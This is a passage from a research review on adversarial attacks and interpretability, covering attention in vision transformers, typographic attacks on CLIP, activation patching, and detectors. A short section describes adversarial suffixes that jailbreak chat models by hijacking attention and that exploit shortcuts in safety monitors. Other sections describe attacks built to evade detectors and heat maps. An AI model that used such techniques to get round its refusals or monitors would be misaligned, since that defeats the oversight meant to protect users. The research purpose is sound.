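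These studies measure how often each network fails, which is weak evidence of how it fails. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) criticises the earlier comparisons for not analysing the role of attention in adversarial training. Most of them also use attacks developed for convolutional networks, as *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out. Attention-Fool uses patches to target attention, and a whole-image attack with the same target might also reduce the transformers' scores.

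### Do the same perturbations fool both?

Testing whether a perturbation made for one network also fools the other gives better evidence about how they fail. If both had the same weaknesses, perturbations should often transfer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that they rarely do when changes are limited to one brightness step. Perturbations made for transformers lowered ResNet accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those made for ResNets lowered transformer accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

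Mahmood and colleagues allowed perturbations 16 times as large and still found a difference. Perturbations made for a ResNet-based model fooled the large transformer ViT-L/16 on 11.8% of ImageNet images, and those made for the transformer fooled the ResNet-based model on 34.3%. Perturbations generally transferred better between models of the same family, but architecture is not the only thing that determines transfer. For example, perturbations made for either of two ResNet-based models fooled the other less than 30% of the time.

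Shao and colleagues also found that perturbations transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. They suspect that attacking a transformer requires coarser patterns, which are less specific to one model. These transformers may instead be harder to disturb with any perturbation not made for them. Measuring how often random noise of the same size fools each network would help separate the two explanations.

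The perturbations also look different. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' examples, those made for transformers follow the borders of the squares that become tokens, while those made for ResNets have no such structure. This is probably because a transformer's first layer processes each square separately. The grid also matters in Gu and colleagues' patch attacks, and attention need not be the cause of either effect.

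A single perturbation can fool both a transformer and a convolutional network, even though perturbations made for one rarely fool the other. Mahmood and colleagues combined a transformer with a ResNet-based model as a defence, assuming that a perturbation would fool only one of them. They then defeated this defence with an attack that blends the gradients of both models and weights the transformer's by its attention. An attacker without access to the models had much less success. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's combined layers failed similarly when an attack targeted all of them together.

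### Changing the attention formula

If the attention formula affects robustness, changing only the formula should change the fooling rate. Takahashi and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with differential attention, which subtracts λ times a second set of attention weights from the first. Their clearest comparison uses transformers with a single attention layer, trained from scratch on CIFAR images. Differential attention made these networks easier to fool in every case.

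The measurements support the explanation that the two sets of weights have opposing gradients. The gradients usually opposed each other in the single-layer networks, and in a larger pretrained model they did so most often in the first layer. Attention layers with the subtraction also reacted more strongly to random noise.

Varying λ gives a more mixed result. With perturbations of at most 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the single-layer network's fooling rate depended on the value of λ at the start of training as follows:

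| Starting λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

If two equally large gradients point in opposite directions, the subtraction multiplies the sensitivity by 1 + λ. This factor rises from 1.5 to 1.95 across the table, but the fooling rate rises and then falls back to where it started. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that subtracting too much makes the network less vulnerable. The formula doesn't predict the fall, so the gradients must also change with λ, or something else must contribute. One candidate is the total weight in each row. It is 1 in standard attention but 1 − λ after the subtraction, so λ also changes how strongly the attention layer contributes to the rest of the network.

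The effect of depth is also uncertain. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, four-layer networks with differential attention had a fooling rate of 28.2% for perturbations of 1/255, compared with 23.1% for standard attention. At 4/255, differential attention had the lower rate, 63.2% compared with 64.9%. On CIFAR-10, extra layers helped networks with differential attention enough that the deep ones resisted small perturbations better than standard transformers.

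Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling in every layer. They assume that each layer multiplies a perturbation by at most *L* in a standard transformer and by at most α*L′* with differential attention, where *L′* is larger than *L* and α is the reduction from cancellation. After *D* layers, the limits are *L*<sup>D</sup> and (α*L′*)<sup>D</sup>. They conclude that differential attention is weaker than standard attention below some depth and stronger above it. But raising two positive numbers to the same power never changes which is larger, so the limits can cross only if α, *L* or *L′* changes with depth. A perturbation may also grow far less than these limits allow.

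The test shows that the attention formula can affect how easily a network is fooled, at least in small networks without adversarial training. When Takahashi and colleagues trained the single-layer network on perturbations of 1/255, its fooling rate at that limit fell from 85.0% to 43.0%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 87.0% to 73.8%. They did not report the same training for standard attention, so it is unclear whether the two formulas would still differ after adversarial training.

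## Do models that read text show the same effects?

Models that answer questions about images also fail on attacked images, and their attention often shifts when they fail. The best evidence that particular attention heads cause an error comes from pictures with misleading words written on them. Far fewer researchers have studied the internal workings of models that process only text.

### Questions about attacked images

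Attention maps appeared to shift under attack as early as 2017. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on MCB and N2NMN, two networks that answer questions about photographs. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who measured suppression and promotion.) Both networks use the question to compute a weight for each region of the image, then answer from the weighted regions. The attacker chose a wrong answer as the target and could change the pixel values by a root mean square of up to 20 brightness steps, a much looser limit than the usual 8/255. The attack succeeded on more than 94% of 30,000 combinations of image, question and target answer.

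In one photograph, both networks normally focused on a stop sign to answer the question. After the attack, they focused on a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign. In another photograph, attention moved from the rail tracks to windows that resemble those of a bus. The researchers inspected maps for only three images by eye, so the evidence does not show how common such shifts are or whether they cause the wrong answers.

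The same group also attacked DenseCap, which first finds objects and then writes a caption for each, with a perturbation designed to change the captions but not the regions. In one picture, DenseCap still drew its boxes around the plates but captioned them "a window on a building".

The question limits which answers an attacker can make the model give. When the target answer did not fit the question, the attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. For example, the attacker could not get MCB to answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". MCB's top answer after the attack was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, and none of its top five answers was an animal. The attack apparently suppressed every sensible answer without promoting the target.

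### Newer vision-language models

Current vision-language models pass tokens from an image encoder to a language model. Much of the evidence about attacks on them still consists of heat maps. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes an attack that makes such a model produce extremely long answers. In its heat maps, attention to the attacked image is stronger than normal and spreads over the whole picture. The paper suggests that the model's attention becomes confused, but does not test this.

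*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in most layers of three models, image regions that receive more attention also tend to be more sensitive to perturbation. The correlation is strongest at a different depth in each model, at layer 17 in LLaVA-7B, layer 6 in LLaVA-13B and layer 29 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The main object in the image could alone produce this correlation, since it attracts attention and also determines the answer.

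In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) tried to correct the shift by training CLIP to produce the same text-guided attention map for an attacked image as the original model produces for the clean one. Averaged over 16 datasets, robust accuracy was 9.58% higher than with the best earlier methods. Making the maps match may also make the underlying features match, so the gain might not come from attention itself.

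Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, intervened inside models that control robots. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They switched an adversarial patch on and off while a simulated robot worked, and chose the feature that followed the patch most consistently. They then changed each token's activations *h* to

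$$\tilde h = h - g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

where *z* is the strength of the feature, *d* its direction and λ the fraction to remove. The switch *g* is 1 when a separate linear probe detects the patch and 0 otherwise.

Without a patch, the model π<sub>0.5</sub> completed 54.4% of its tasks. When the patch appeared ten times per attempt, it completed 26.0%, and the intervention raised this to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. On a second model, SmolVLA, the intervention raised success from 6.2% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 attempts. Subtracting the feature all the time lowered π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%. Either the feature also helps the model complete tasks, or the model tolerates this kind of change badly. Suppressing a random feature by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations, but Horiba and colleagues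 do not report doing so.

### Which parts of CLIP read misleading words?

A typographic attack needs only a misleading word, such as "goose" on a picture of a cat. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such words reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the effect in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its class token with a text description of each class. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other the added word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually with depth, while the word probe's was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, ending above 99% in all the models tested.

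To find the heads responsible, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on the text:

$$T=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}a_t}{\sum_{t}a_t}$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the class token's attention weight for image token *t*. In ViT-B, the smallest model, only a few heads scored far above the rest. They were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve quickly just after them.

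Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads in order, starting with the highest score. They switched off each head's contribution to the class token and kept it off if accuracy on attacked images rose. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full percentage point. The table gives the results for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows the results for a simpler defence, which finds the text with a separate detector and blurs it.

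| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Clean images | With a misleading word | Word, heads off | Word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

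Switching off eight heads in ViT-B recovers almost three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the words. Switching off the same heads also improves accuracy on photographs of real objects with sticky notes on them. The five models gained between 9 and 31 points across three sets of these photographs.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the attention in these heads instead of removing it. The written word became a less likely answer when they made the class token attend more to itself and less to the image, and a more likely answer when they did the opposite. The intervention also made the models worse at reading. ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, as one would expect if these heads carry information about written words in general.

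Blurring the text works better than switching off heads at every model size, by almost 11 points in ViT-G. Some of the word's influence on ViT-G must therefore reach the class token another way, perhaps through heads that were left on, or indirectly through image tokens elsewhere in the picture.

### Would any other heads do?

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared CLIP's text-reading heads with random ones. They learned a separate dictionary of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. One of their two methods for choosing heads looks for features that respond to images with little in common except writing. In the chosen heads, they redirected all the class token's attention to itself.

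On 5,000 pictures with words edited into the scene, this intervention raised the accuracy of five CLIP models by 12.8 to 23.3 points. For comparison, the paper also tested 20 random sets of equally many heads from the same layers of each model. The average effect of these random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. The chosen heads did better than the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest model. Random sets also lowered accuracy more on clean images, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the chosen heads. The largest gain in the paper, 46.9 points, comes from a collection of fewer than 200 photographs.

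The heads seem to detect the look of writing rather than readable words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, their text-based score ranked the heads in almost the same order in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order in ViT-H/14 (0.79). But in ViT-B/16, the smaller model, even a blank border predicted which heads mattered almost as well as real words did, so some of its "reading" heads may respond to anything at the edge of the image. The model still answers with the particular word, so the values these heads pass on must carry some information about the letters.

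*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing features for written text in CLIP's last layer raised accuracy under typographic attack from 54% to 79% on one benchmark and from 66% to 72% on another.

### The effect shrinks in complete vision-language models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the image encoders of three families of vision-language models. These models answer from all the image tokens instead of a class token, so the researchers set the chosen heads' whole output to zero. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.8% of the questions correctly without misleading words and 50.7% with them on the easiest of three attacked sets. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on that set to 51.7%, and switching off random heads raised it to 51.8%. Switching off the chosen heads helped more than switching off random ones only on the hardest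 set, by 0.9 percentage points.

Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 74.1% to 75.8% on the easiest set, and InternVL3.5 8B did not improve. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, had reported "substantial gains" for such models, but the later results support a more modest claim.

Hufe and colleagues had expected this kind of difficulty. Their intervention stops certain heads from copying the word into the class token, but the image tokens that cover the writing still contain the word, so a language model that receives those tokens can read it.

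Such specialised heads may not exist in other models or for other kinds of difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some CLIP heads respond strongly to misleading words, but finds no consistent pattern of heads for ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs. BLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which also connect images and text, showed no marked differences between heads on any of the four kinds of difficult image tested.

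### A small language model that completes acronyms

The most detailed text-only study, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), uses a very simple task. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, has to complete acronyms in prompts such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the correct continuation is "O".

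They first used activation patching to find the heads that do the task. They ran the model on a prompt with a different third word, copied one head's output from that run into the original run, and measured how far the correct letter's lead over the highest-scoring wrong letter fell. Three heads mattered most: 10.10 (layer 10, head 10), 9.9 and 8.11. Further tests suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

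They then searched for third words that make the model fail and collected 1,000 such prompts. Words beginning with A were about six times over-represented among them, and words beginning with S about three times. To see which heads were responsible, they calculated how much each head's output adds to a letter's logit:

$$\text{contribution}_k = W_U[k]\cdot h$$

Here *h* is the head's output and *W*<sub>U</sub>[*k*] is the direction that the model's last step uses for letter *k*. For words beginning with A, all three heads favoured wrong letters over the correct one. Head 10.10 did so most strongly and consistently favoured Q.

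The intervention shows that these heads do the task, but the evidence linking head 10.10 to the errors comes only from the calculation. Replacing the output of 10.10 on the failing prompts and checking whether the model then predicts "A" would test that link directly. The prompts also aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because swapping the third word usually changes the correct letter.

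Changing a single word can also change a text classifier's answer. There seems to be no comparable study of these word-substitution attacks in which researchers intervened on the model to locate the heads or feed-forward units responsible.

### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of text at the end of a request that gets a chat model to answer when it would normally refuse. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that the suffix supplies an outsized share of what attention brings to the last positions of the prompt, and that blocking this path usually undoes the suffix's effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) reports that in four smaller text classifiers, the signal first forms in early feed-forward activations, and attention then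 carries it to other positions.

### What does "small" mean for text?

The suffix result resembles the way an image patch captures a vision transformer's attention, but the two are hard to compare closely because the inputs differ. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step out of 255, and PGD relies on many such steps. Text has no equivalent, because no word lies a tiny distance from "cat" in the direction of the gradient. Fahradyan and colleagues made small changes to Pythia's input by altering the token vectors instead of the text.

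A suffix is also plainly visible, like a patch or a word on a sticky note. Its size is measured in tokens, and even one token can be a large part of a short input. The acronym prompts have about seven tokens, so swapping one word replaces about a seventh of the input. By comparison, a patch that fills one square of a vision transformer's grid replaces one token in 196.

A small edit to text can also change its meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives an example in which changing one letter turns "bear" into "beer", so an image generator that then draws a beer has made no mistake. Changing every pixel in a picture of a bear by 8/255 almost never turns it into a picture of something else, so attacks on images can usually rely on the size limit alone. Attacks on text also need a rule about meaning, such as a ban on edits that create new words.

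## Do these internal changes cause the error, and can the measuring tools be fooled?

Researchers can intervene on a network in two ways to test whether an internal change causes the error. In a necessity test, they undo one change while the network processes the attacked image. If the network then gives the right answer, the error depended on that change. In a sufficiency test, they make only that change while the network processes the clean image. If the error appears, the change is enough to cause it.

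An internal change can be necessary for an error without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose the true class leads by 6 on a clean image, and an attack works through two channels that each reduce the lead by 4, leaving it at −2. Restoring either channel brings the lead back to 2, so each change is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because making only one of them in the clean image also leaves a lead of 2. If each channel reduces the lead by 7 instead, either change is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because restoring one channel still leaves the lead at −1.

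### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching, the method García-Carrasco and colleagues used on acronyms, copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes an early use of the method on a language model that correctly placed the Space Needle in Seattle. Researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until "Seattle" became much less likely, then restored internal states to see which ones made that answer likely again.

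A 2024 Stanford course report, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* by Rathi and Yu, applies the method to attacked images in GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean image and save every channel's feature map.
2. Run the attacked image and record the logits.
3. Run the attacked image again, but overwrite one channel's feature map with the saved clean one and let the later layers compute from the mixture.
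4. Repeat the third step for every other channel.

Unlike switching a channel off, this inserts values that the network really computed for that photograph. Let *D* be the true class's logit minus the target's. The patch effect is the share of the lost lead that returns:

$$\text{patch effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{attacked}}}$$

If the lead is 12 on the clean image, −8 on the attacked image and −4 after patching, then patching restores 4 of the 20 points lost, an effect of 0.2. The network still gives the wrong answer, since reversing the error would require an effect above 0.4.

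Rathi and Yu attacked 256 ImageNet photographs, each towards a random class. The best single channel for an image had an effect about 0.2 above the average channel's. They also searched for small circuits of connected channels, most with two or three members, which had an average effect of 0.26. In one example in the paper, patching a circuit turned "ox" back into "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence, but the average suggests that most circuits recovered much less. An effect of 0.2 or 0.26 leaves around three-quarters of the lost lead unexplained, although Rathi and Yu conclude that the adversarial effect sits in a single channel or small circuit.

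They found no channel that responds to attacks in general. Across the 256 images, 184 different channels came out best at least once. When they attacked one photograph towards 256 different classes, 54 channels did, and when they attacked 256 photographs towards one class, 87 did. The best channel therefore depends on both the photograph and the target class.

### Why the size and depth of a patch matter

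Nearly all the best channels, 254 of 256, were in the 32nd convolutional layer or later, out of 57. Rathi and Yu infer that PGD exploits the later layers. But late channels have an advantage in this test because they are close to the logits. In a last layer whose channel averages feed straight into the logits, the patch effect of channel *k* is

$$e_k=\frac{(w_k^{t_0}-w_k^{t})\,(\bar A_k^{\text{clean}}-\bar A_k^{\text{attacked}})}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{attacked}}}$$

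where *w* is the channel's weight for the true class *t*<sub>0</sub> or the target *t*, and *Ā* is its average activation. These effects add up to exactly 1 however the error arose. They show how the change in the logits divides among the last channels, but not where it started.

We learn even less from restoring a block's whole output, because everything after it then becomes clean too and the right answer has to return. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used this fact to check its method on models processing corrupted photographs, and replacing a whole block's output brought back the clean margin exactly in every run. Replacing only one block's attention or MLP output was a real test, because the rest of the corrupted signal still passed through. In InternVL3-2B, restoring any single one of these outputs recovered little, and restoring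 some early ones made matters worse for certain kinds of corruption. These were ordinary corruptions, but the same logic applies to attacks.

A small patch in an early layer is informative because its result is not fixed in advance. The later layers still receive the attacked versions of all the other channels, so the patch may not change the answer.

The best evidence that internal changes are sufficient to cause the error comes from Coppola and Lee (2024), *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*. They ran clean images through a network but replaced a few first-layer channels with the versions produced by the attacked images. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing one set of three of the 16 first-layer channels reduced accuracy by 98 percentage points on images the network had classified correctly. Most of the other 559 possible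 sets of three had little effect. The perturbations came from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at the usual limit of 8/255. The same channels mattered most under the C&W attack and under HopSkipJump, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

The vulnerable channels tended to have filters with larger weights. Doubling a filter's weights doubles how much its output changes for a given change in input, so these channels may matter mainly because they change the most. Adding random changes of the same size to them would show whether the pattern of the adversarial changes matters too.

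Changing three channels in the first layer can thus cause an error, while Rathi and Yu found that restoring single early channels hardly helps. Both can be true of the same network if several groups of early channels can each produce the error. Restoring one channel then leaves the others still causing it, as in the example where each channel reduces the lead by 7. Running both tests on the same network and attack would settle this. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions, but it studies how vision-language models choose between an object's colour in the picture and its usual colour, and it involves no attack.

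In a transformer, the effect of copying in a clean token depends on the layer as well as the token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects. When two of three objects were removed from an image, the model answered 1. Copying in the remaining object's token from the original image raised the answer to 2, but only at layers 7 and 8. It never raised the answer to 3. A researcher who tried only other layers would have concluded that the token was irrelevant. The strongest necessity test on an attacked transformer is still the DETR experiment, where copying in one clean token undid nearly all the damage from the attention-only attack.

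Like other interventions, patching can give misleading results because it can create combinations of activations that no input produces. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying language models, cites 2025 research in which some large patch effects came from parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. The library measures how far each patched activation lies from the usual range and flags large effects that come from unusual activations. Such a check is hard to apply to attacked images because their activations may be unusual even before patching.

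### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Attention maps have a more basic problem, because they show attention weights but not value vectors. Token *j* adds *a*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> to another token's update, where *a*<sub>j</sub> is its attention weight and *v*<sub>j</sub> its value vector, so a token with a large weight adds little if its value vector is short.

Suppose the class token draws on two tokens, one from the background with the value (0.1, 0) and one from a dog with the value (0, 5). An attack swaps their weights:

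| | Background weight | Dog weight | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.01, 4.5) |
| Attacked image | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.09, 0.5) |

After the attack, a map of the weights would show 90% of the attention on the background. But the dog still contributes 0.5 to the update, over five times the background's 0.09.

The shift matters here because attention weights add up to one. The background token adds almost nothing itself, but it takes weight away from the dog token, whose contribution falls by 4. If the dog token's value had been (0, 0.05), the same shift would have changed the update by less than 0.1, but the map of the weights would look identical. Even a large contribution may point in a direction that later layers ignore.

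*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that early studies of language models read attention weights as explanations, partly because some heads showed clear patterns, such as linking verbs to their objects. It argues that only interventions can establish which parts of a model drive its output. Attention rollout does not solve the problem, since it omits the value vectors, as raw attention maps do. Gu and colleagues produced better evidence than either kind of map by smoothing the attention weights and measuring the fooling rate.

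### Attacks that leave the heat map intact

Attackers can test necessity too. If they avoid a particular internal change and still cause the error, that change was not necessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, did this with heat maps. Their attack, ADV², searches for an image *x′* within the size limit that minimises

$$\ell_{\text{class}}(f(x'),t)+\lambda\,\lVert g(x')-m\rVert_2^2$$

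The first term is small when the network *f* predicts the target class *t*. The second is small when the heat map *g(x′)* matches a map *m* the attacker chose, such as the clean image's map. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Tests of the ADV² attack covered ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and four ways of drawing maps: class activation mapping, gradients, a separate network that predicts the map, and a search for the regions whose removal changes the answer. ADV² produced the target class at least 96% of the time in every combination, and 100% of the time with class activation maps. The maps' average overlap with the clean ones, measured as intersection over union, was above 0.5 for all four methods. For the predicted maps on one network, the overlap was 0.29 under ordinary PGD and 0.93 under ADV².

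Zhang and colleagues say this happens because the maps describe only part of how the network reaches an answer. An image can therefore cause an error without shifting the map, so a normal-looking map doesn't show that the image is safe.

### Do maps for both classes reveal the attack?

Xu and colleagues replied in 2019 that ADV² had preserved only the map for the class the network predicts. That class changes during the attack, so the comparison is between, for example, the clean image's "dog" map and the attacked image's "frog" map. In their own examples, such as the badger, the maps for both classes had changed. They suggested that comparing the maps for both classes would make an attack harder to hide.

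Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, tested this suggestion and proved a version of it. The two groups share two members, so the test is not fully independent. Because a class activation map, suitably scaled, adds up to the class's logit *Z*, the absolute changes in the map must add up to at least the change in the logit. If *M*<sub>c</sub> is the map for class *c*, then for any successful attack

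$$\lVert M_{t_0}(x)-M_{t_0}(x')\rVert_1+\lVert M_t(x)-M_t(x')\rVert_1\;\ge\;Z(x)_{t_0}-Z(x)_t$$

This is because the fall in the true class's logit plus the rise in the target's equals the true class's lead on the clean image plus the target's lead on the attacked one. If the attack has worked, the target's lead cannot be negative, so the total is at least the true class's lead on the clean image. With clean logits of 12 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", the two maps must change by at least 11 between them.

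Boopathy and colleagues then ran attacks that tried to keep the maps unchanged. Their main example was an image of a monkey that the network misclassified as a fish. The attack could hide the change in the "monkey" map, and did so more easily as the limit on perturbation size grew, but the "fish" map then changed even more than under ordinary PGD. When the attack had to preserve both maps, the total change stayed high at every size limit.

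They also trained networks to keep their maps stable under perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a network trained to keep both kinds of map stable had 27.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD. Training for stability in the true class's map alone gave 6.5%, about the same as ordinary training (6.0%), presumably because the attack could still raise another class's score. Adversarial training gave 17.0%, but this was a weak baseline, since Bai and colleagues measured 46.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

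The proof is sound, but it mostly restates that an attack has to change the logits. It doesn't show that the maps shift to a different region, and a map that has weakened evenly can still look the same once rescaled for display. The comparison also requires the clean image, which someone inspecting a suspicious photograph would not have.

### When the features come from a second network

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem for language models, because their features belong to a second network that only approximates the original model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call this kind of network an interpretable replacement network. They also examine transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output instead of reconstructing a layer's activations.

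Tests reported in September 2026 covered five small open models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They measured the overlap (intersection over union) between the 20 most active features before and after a sentence was reworded. When one word was swapped for a synonym, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network, so about 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. When another language model paraphrased the full sentence, the average ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features.

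These figures alone do not show that the replacement networks are wrong, because the model itself may process the new sentence differently. A single synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the approximation error directly. For each layer of GPT-2, they took a region of activation space around a sentence and its rewordings, and used formal verification to prove an upper limit on the error anywhere in that region. They also searched the region for points with large errors, which gives a lower limit on the worst case. Both limits rose in later layers, so loose proofs alone do not explain the growing error. In layer 1, the sparse autoencoder's error was provably below 1 for a typical sentence, but rewording could change the model's own activations by a similar amount.

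Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 to account for the verifier's limits cut the proven maximum error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

In their most striking example, a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample, the biology features drop out of the top eight. PGD found the point where this happens by searching among mixtures of the activations for different rewordings, so that point may not correspond to any actual sentence. The result shows what the autoencoder could do within that region, but not that changing "someone" to "somebody" removed the features, as the example seems to suggest.

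A feature that appears only in an attacked run can reflect either a change in the model or a failure of the approximation. Comparing the reconstruction error on the clean and attacked inputs would help tell them apart.

### Detectors that read attention

Researchers can also use detectors to test how closely an internal change is tied to the error. If an attack cannot succeed without the change, it should not be able to evade a detector for that change.

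Early detectors used the importance of individual pixels. One such detector removed each pixel in turn to score its importance, and the scores varied more in attacked images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to promotion, because removing a pixel that supports the target class can sharply lower that class's probability. Removing each pixel of a 224-by-224 image in turn takes about 50,000 runs of the network. *CausAdv* (2024) instead flags an image when few or none of a convolutional network's filters causally support the predicted class.

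*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial images aimed at vision transformers. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of an image, to hide half of the image's squares at random and reconstruct them. This removes much of any perturbation in those squares. For patch attacks, the autoencoder runs twice so that the whole image is replaced. The classifier then processes the original and reconstructed images. One detector compares the class token's attention between the two, computed with rollout, and the other compares the class token itself. Each detector flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

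The table shows how well each detector separates attacked images from clean ones on Tiny-ImageNet. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CaiT is a vision transformer that adds the class token only in its last layers.

| Attack | ViT-B, attention | ViT-B, class token | DeiT, attention | DeiT, class token | CaiT, attention | CaiT, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 1.000 |
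| C&W | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.872 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.901 |

How clearly changes in attention indicate an attack depends on the transformer. On ViT-B, attention is a better sign of patch attacks than the class token is, but the class token is better for whole-image attacks, as one would expect if patches work by capturing attention. On DeiT and CaiT, the class token is the better sign of every attack, including patches.

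The ViT-B detectors in this test use only the second of 12 layers, so PGD leaves clear traces near the input, as Siddiqui and Breuel found in a ResNet. However, the perturbations were large, up to about 15 brightness steps, and Sun and colleagues scored the detectors only on successful attacks and clean images. Failed attacks or random noise of the same size might also trigger the detectors, which would mean they detect the disturbance rather than the error.

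An earlier defence, ARMRO, looks for squares that receive unusually high attention and covers them with the image's average. Without a defence, two patch attacks reduced ViT-B's accuracy to below 30% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but with ARMRO they fooled it on less than 10% of images. This shows that attention can locate a patch, but not that attention caused the error, because covering the patch removes the whole attack.

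Sun and colleagues also designed an attack to evade their own detectors by keeping both attention and the class token similar in the original and reconstructed images. This constraint made the attack much less effective. Ordinary C&W fooled ViT-B on almost every image, but the adapted version fooled it on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of clean images, 24.3% and 11.6% of images still fooled the classifier and escaped both detectors. Allowing 5% false alarms reduced these figures to 6.7% and 5.6%.

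Sun and colleagues conclude that the adapted attack fails, but at the stricter false-alarm rate the detectors missed more than two-fifths of the successful attacks on CIFAR-100. An error therefore does not require a large change in these signals. A stronger attack might evade the detectors more often. Choosing the hidden squares at random makes the gradient noisy, but attackers have overcome randomness in other defences by averaging over it.

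## Why can such small changes have such large effects?

Tiny changes can add up, as they did in the linear unit with 150,528 inputs, but this does not explain why training produces directions that an attacker can exploit, or why a perturbation made for one network sometimes works on another. Researchers have proposed several explanations that would apply to any architecture. Some researchers look for the cause in the training data, and others in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. More recently, researchers have studied superposition, the packing of overlapping features into one layer.

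### Faint patterns that predict the class

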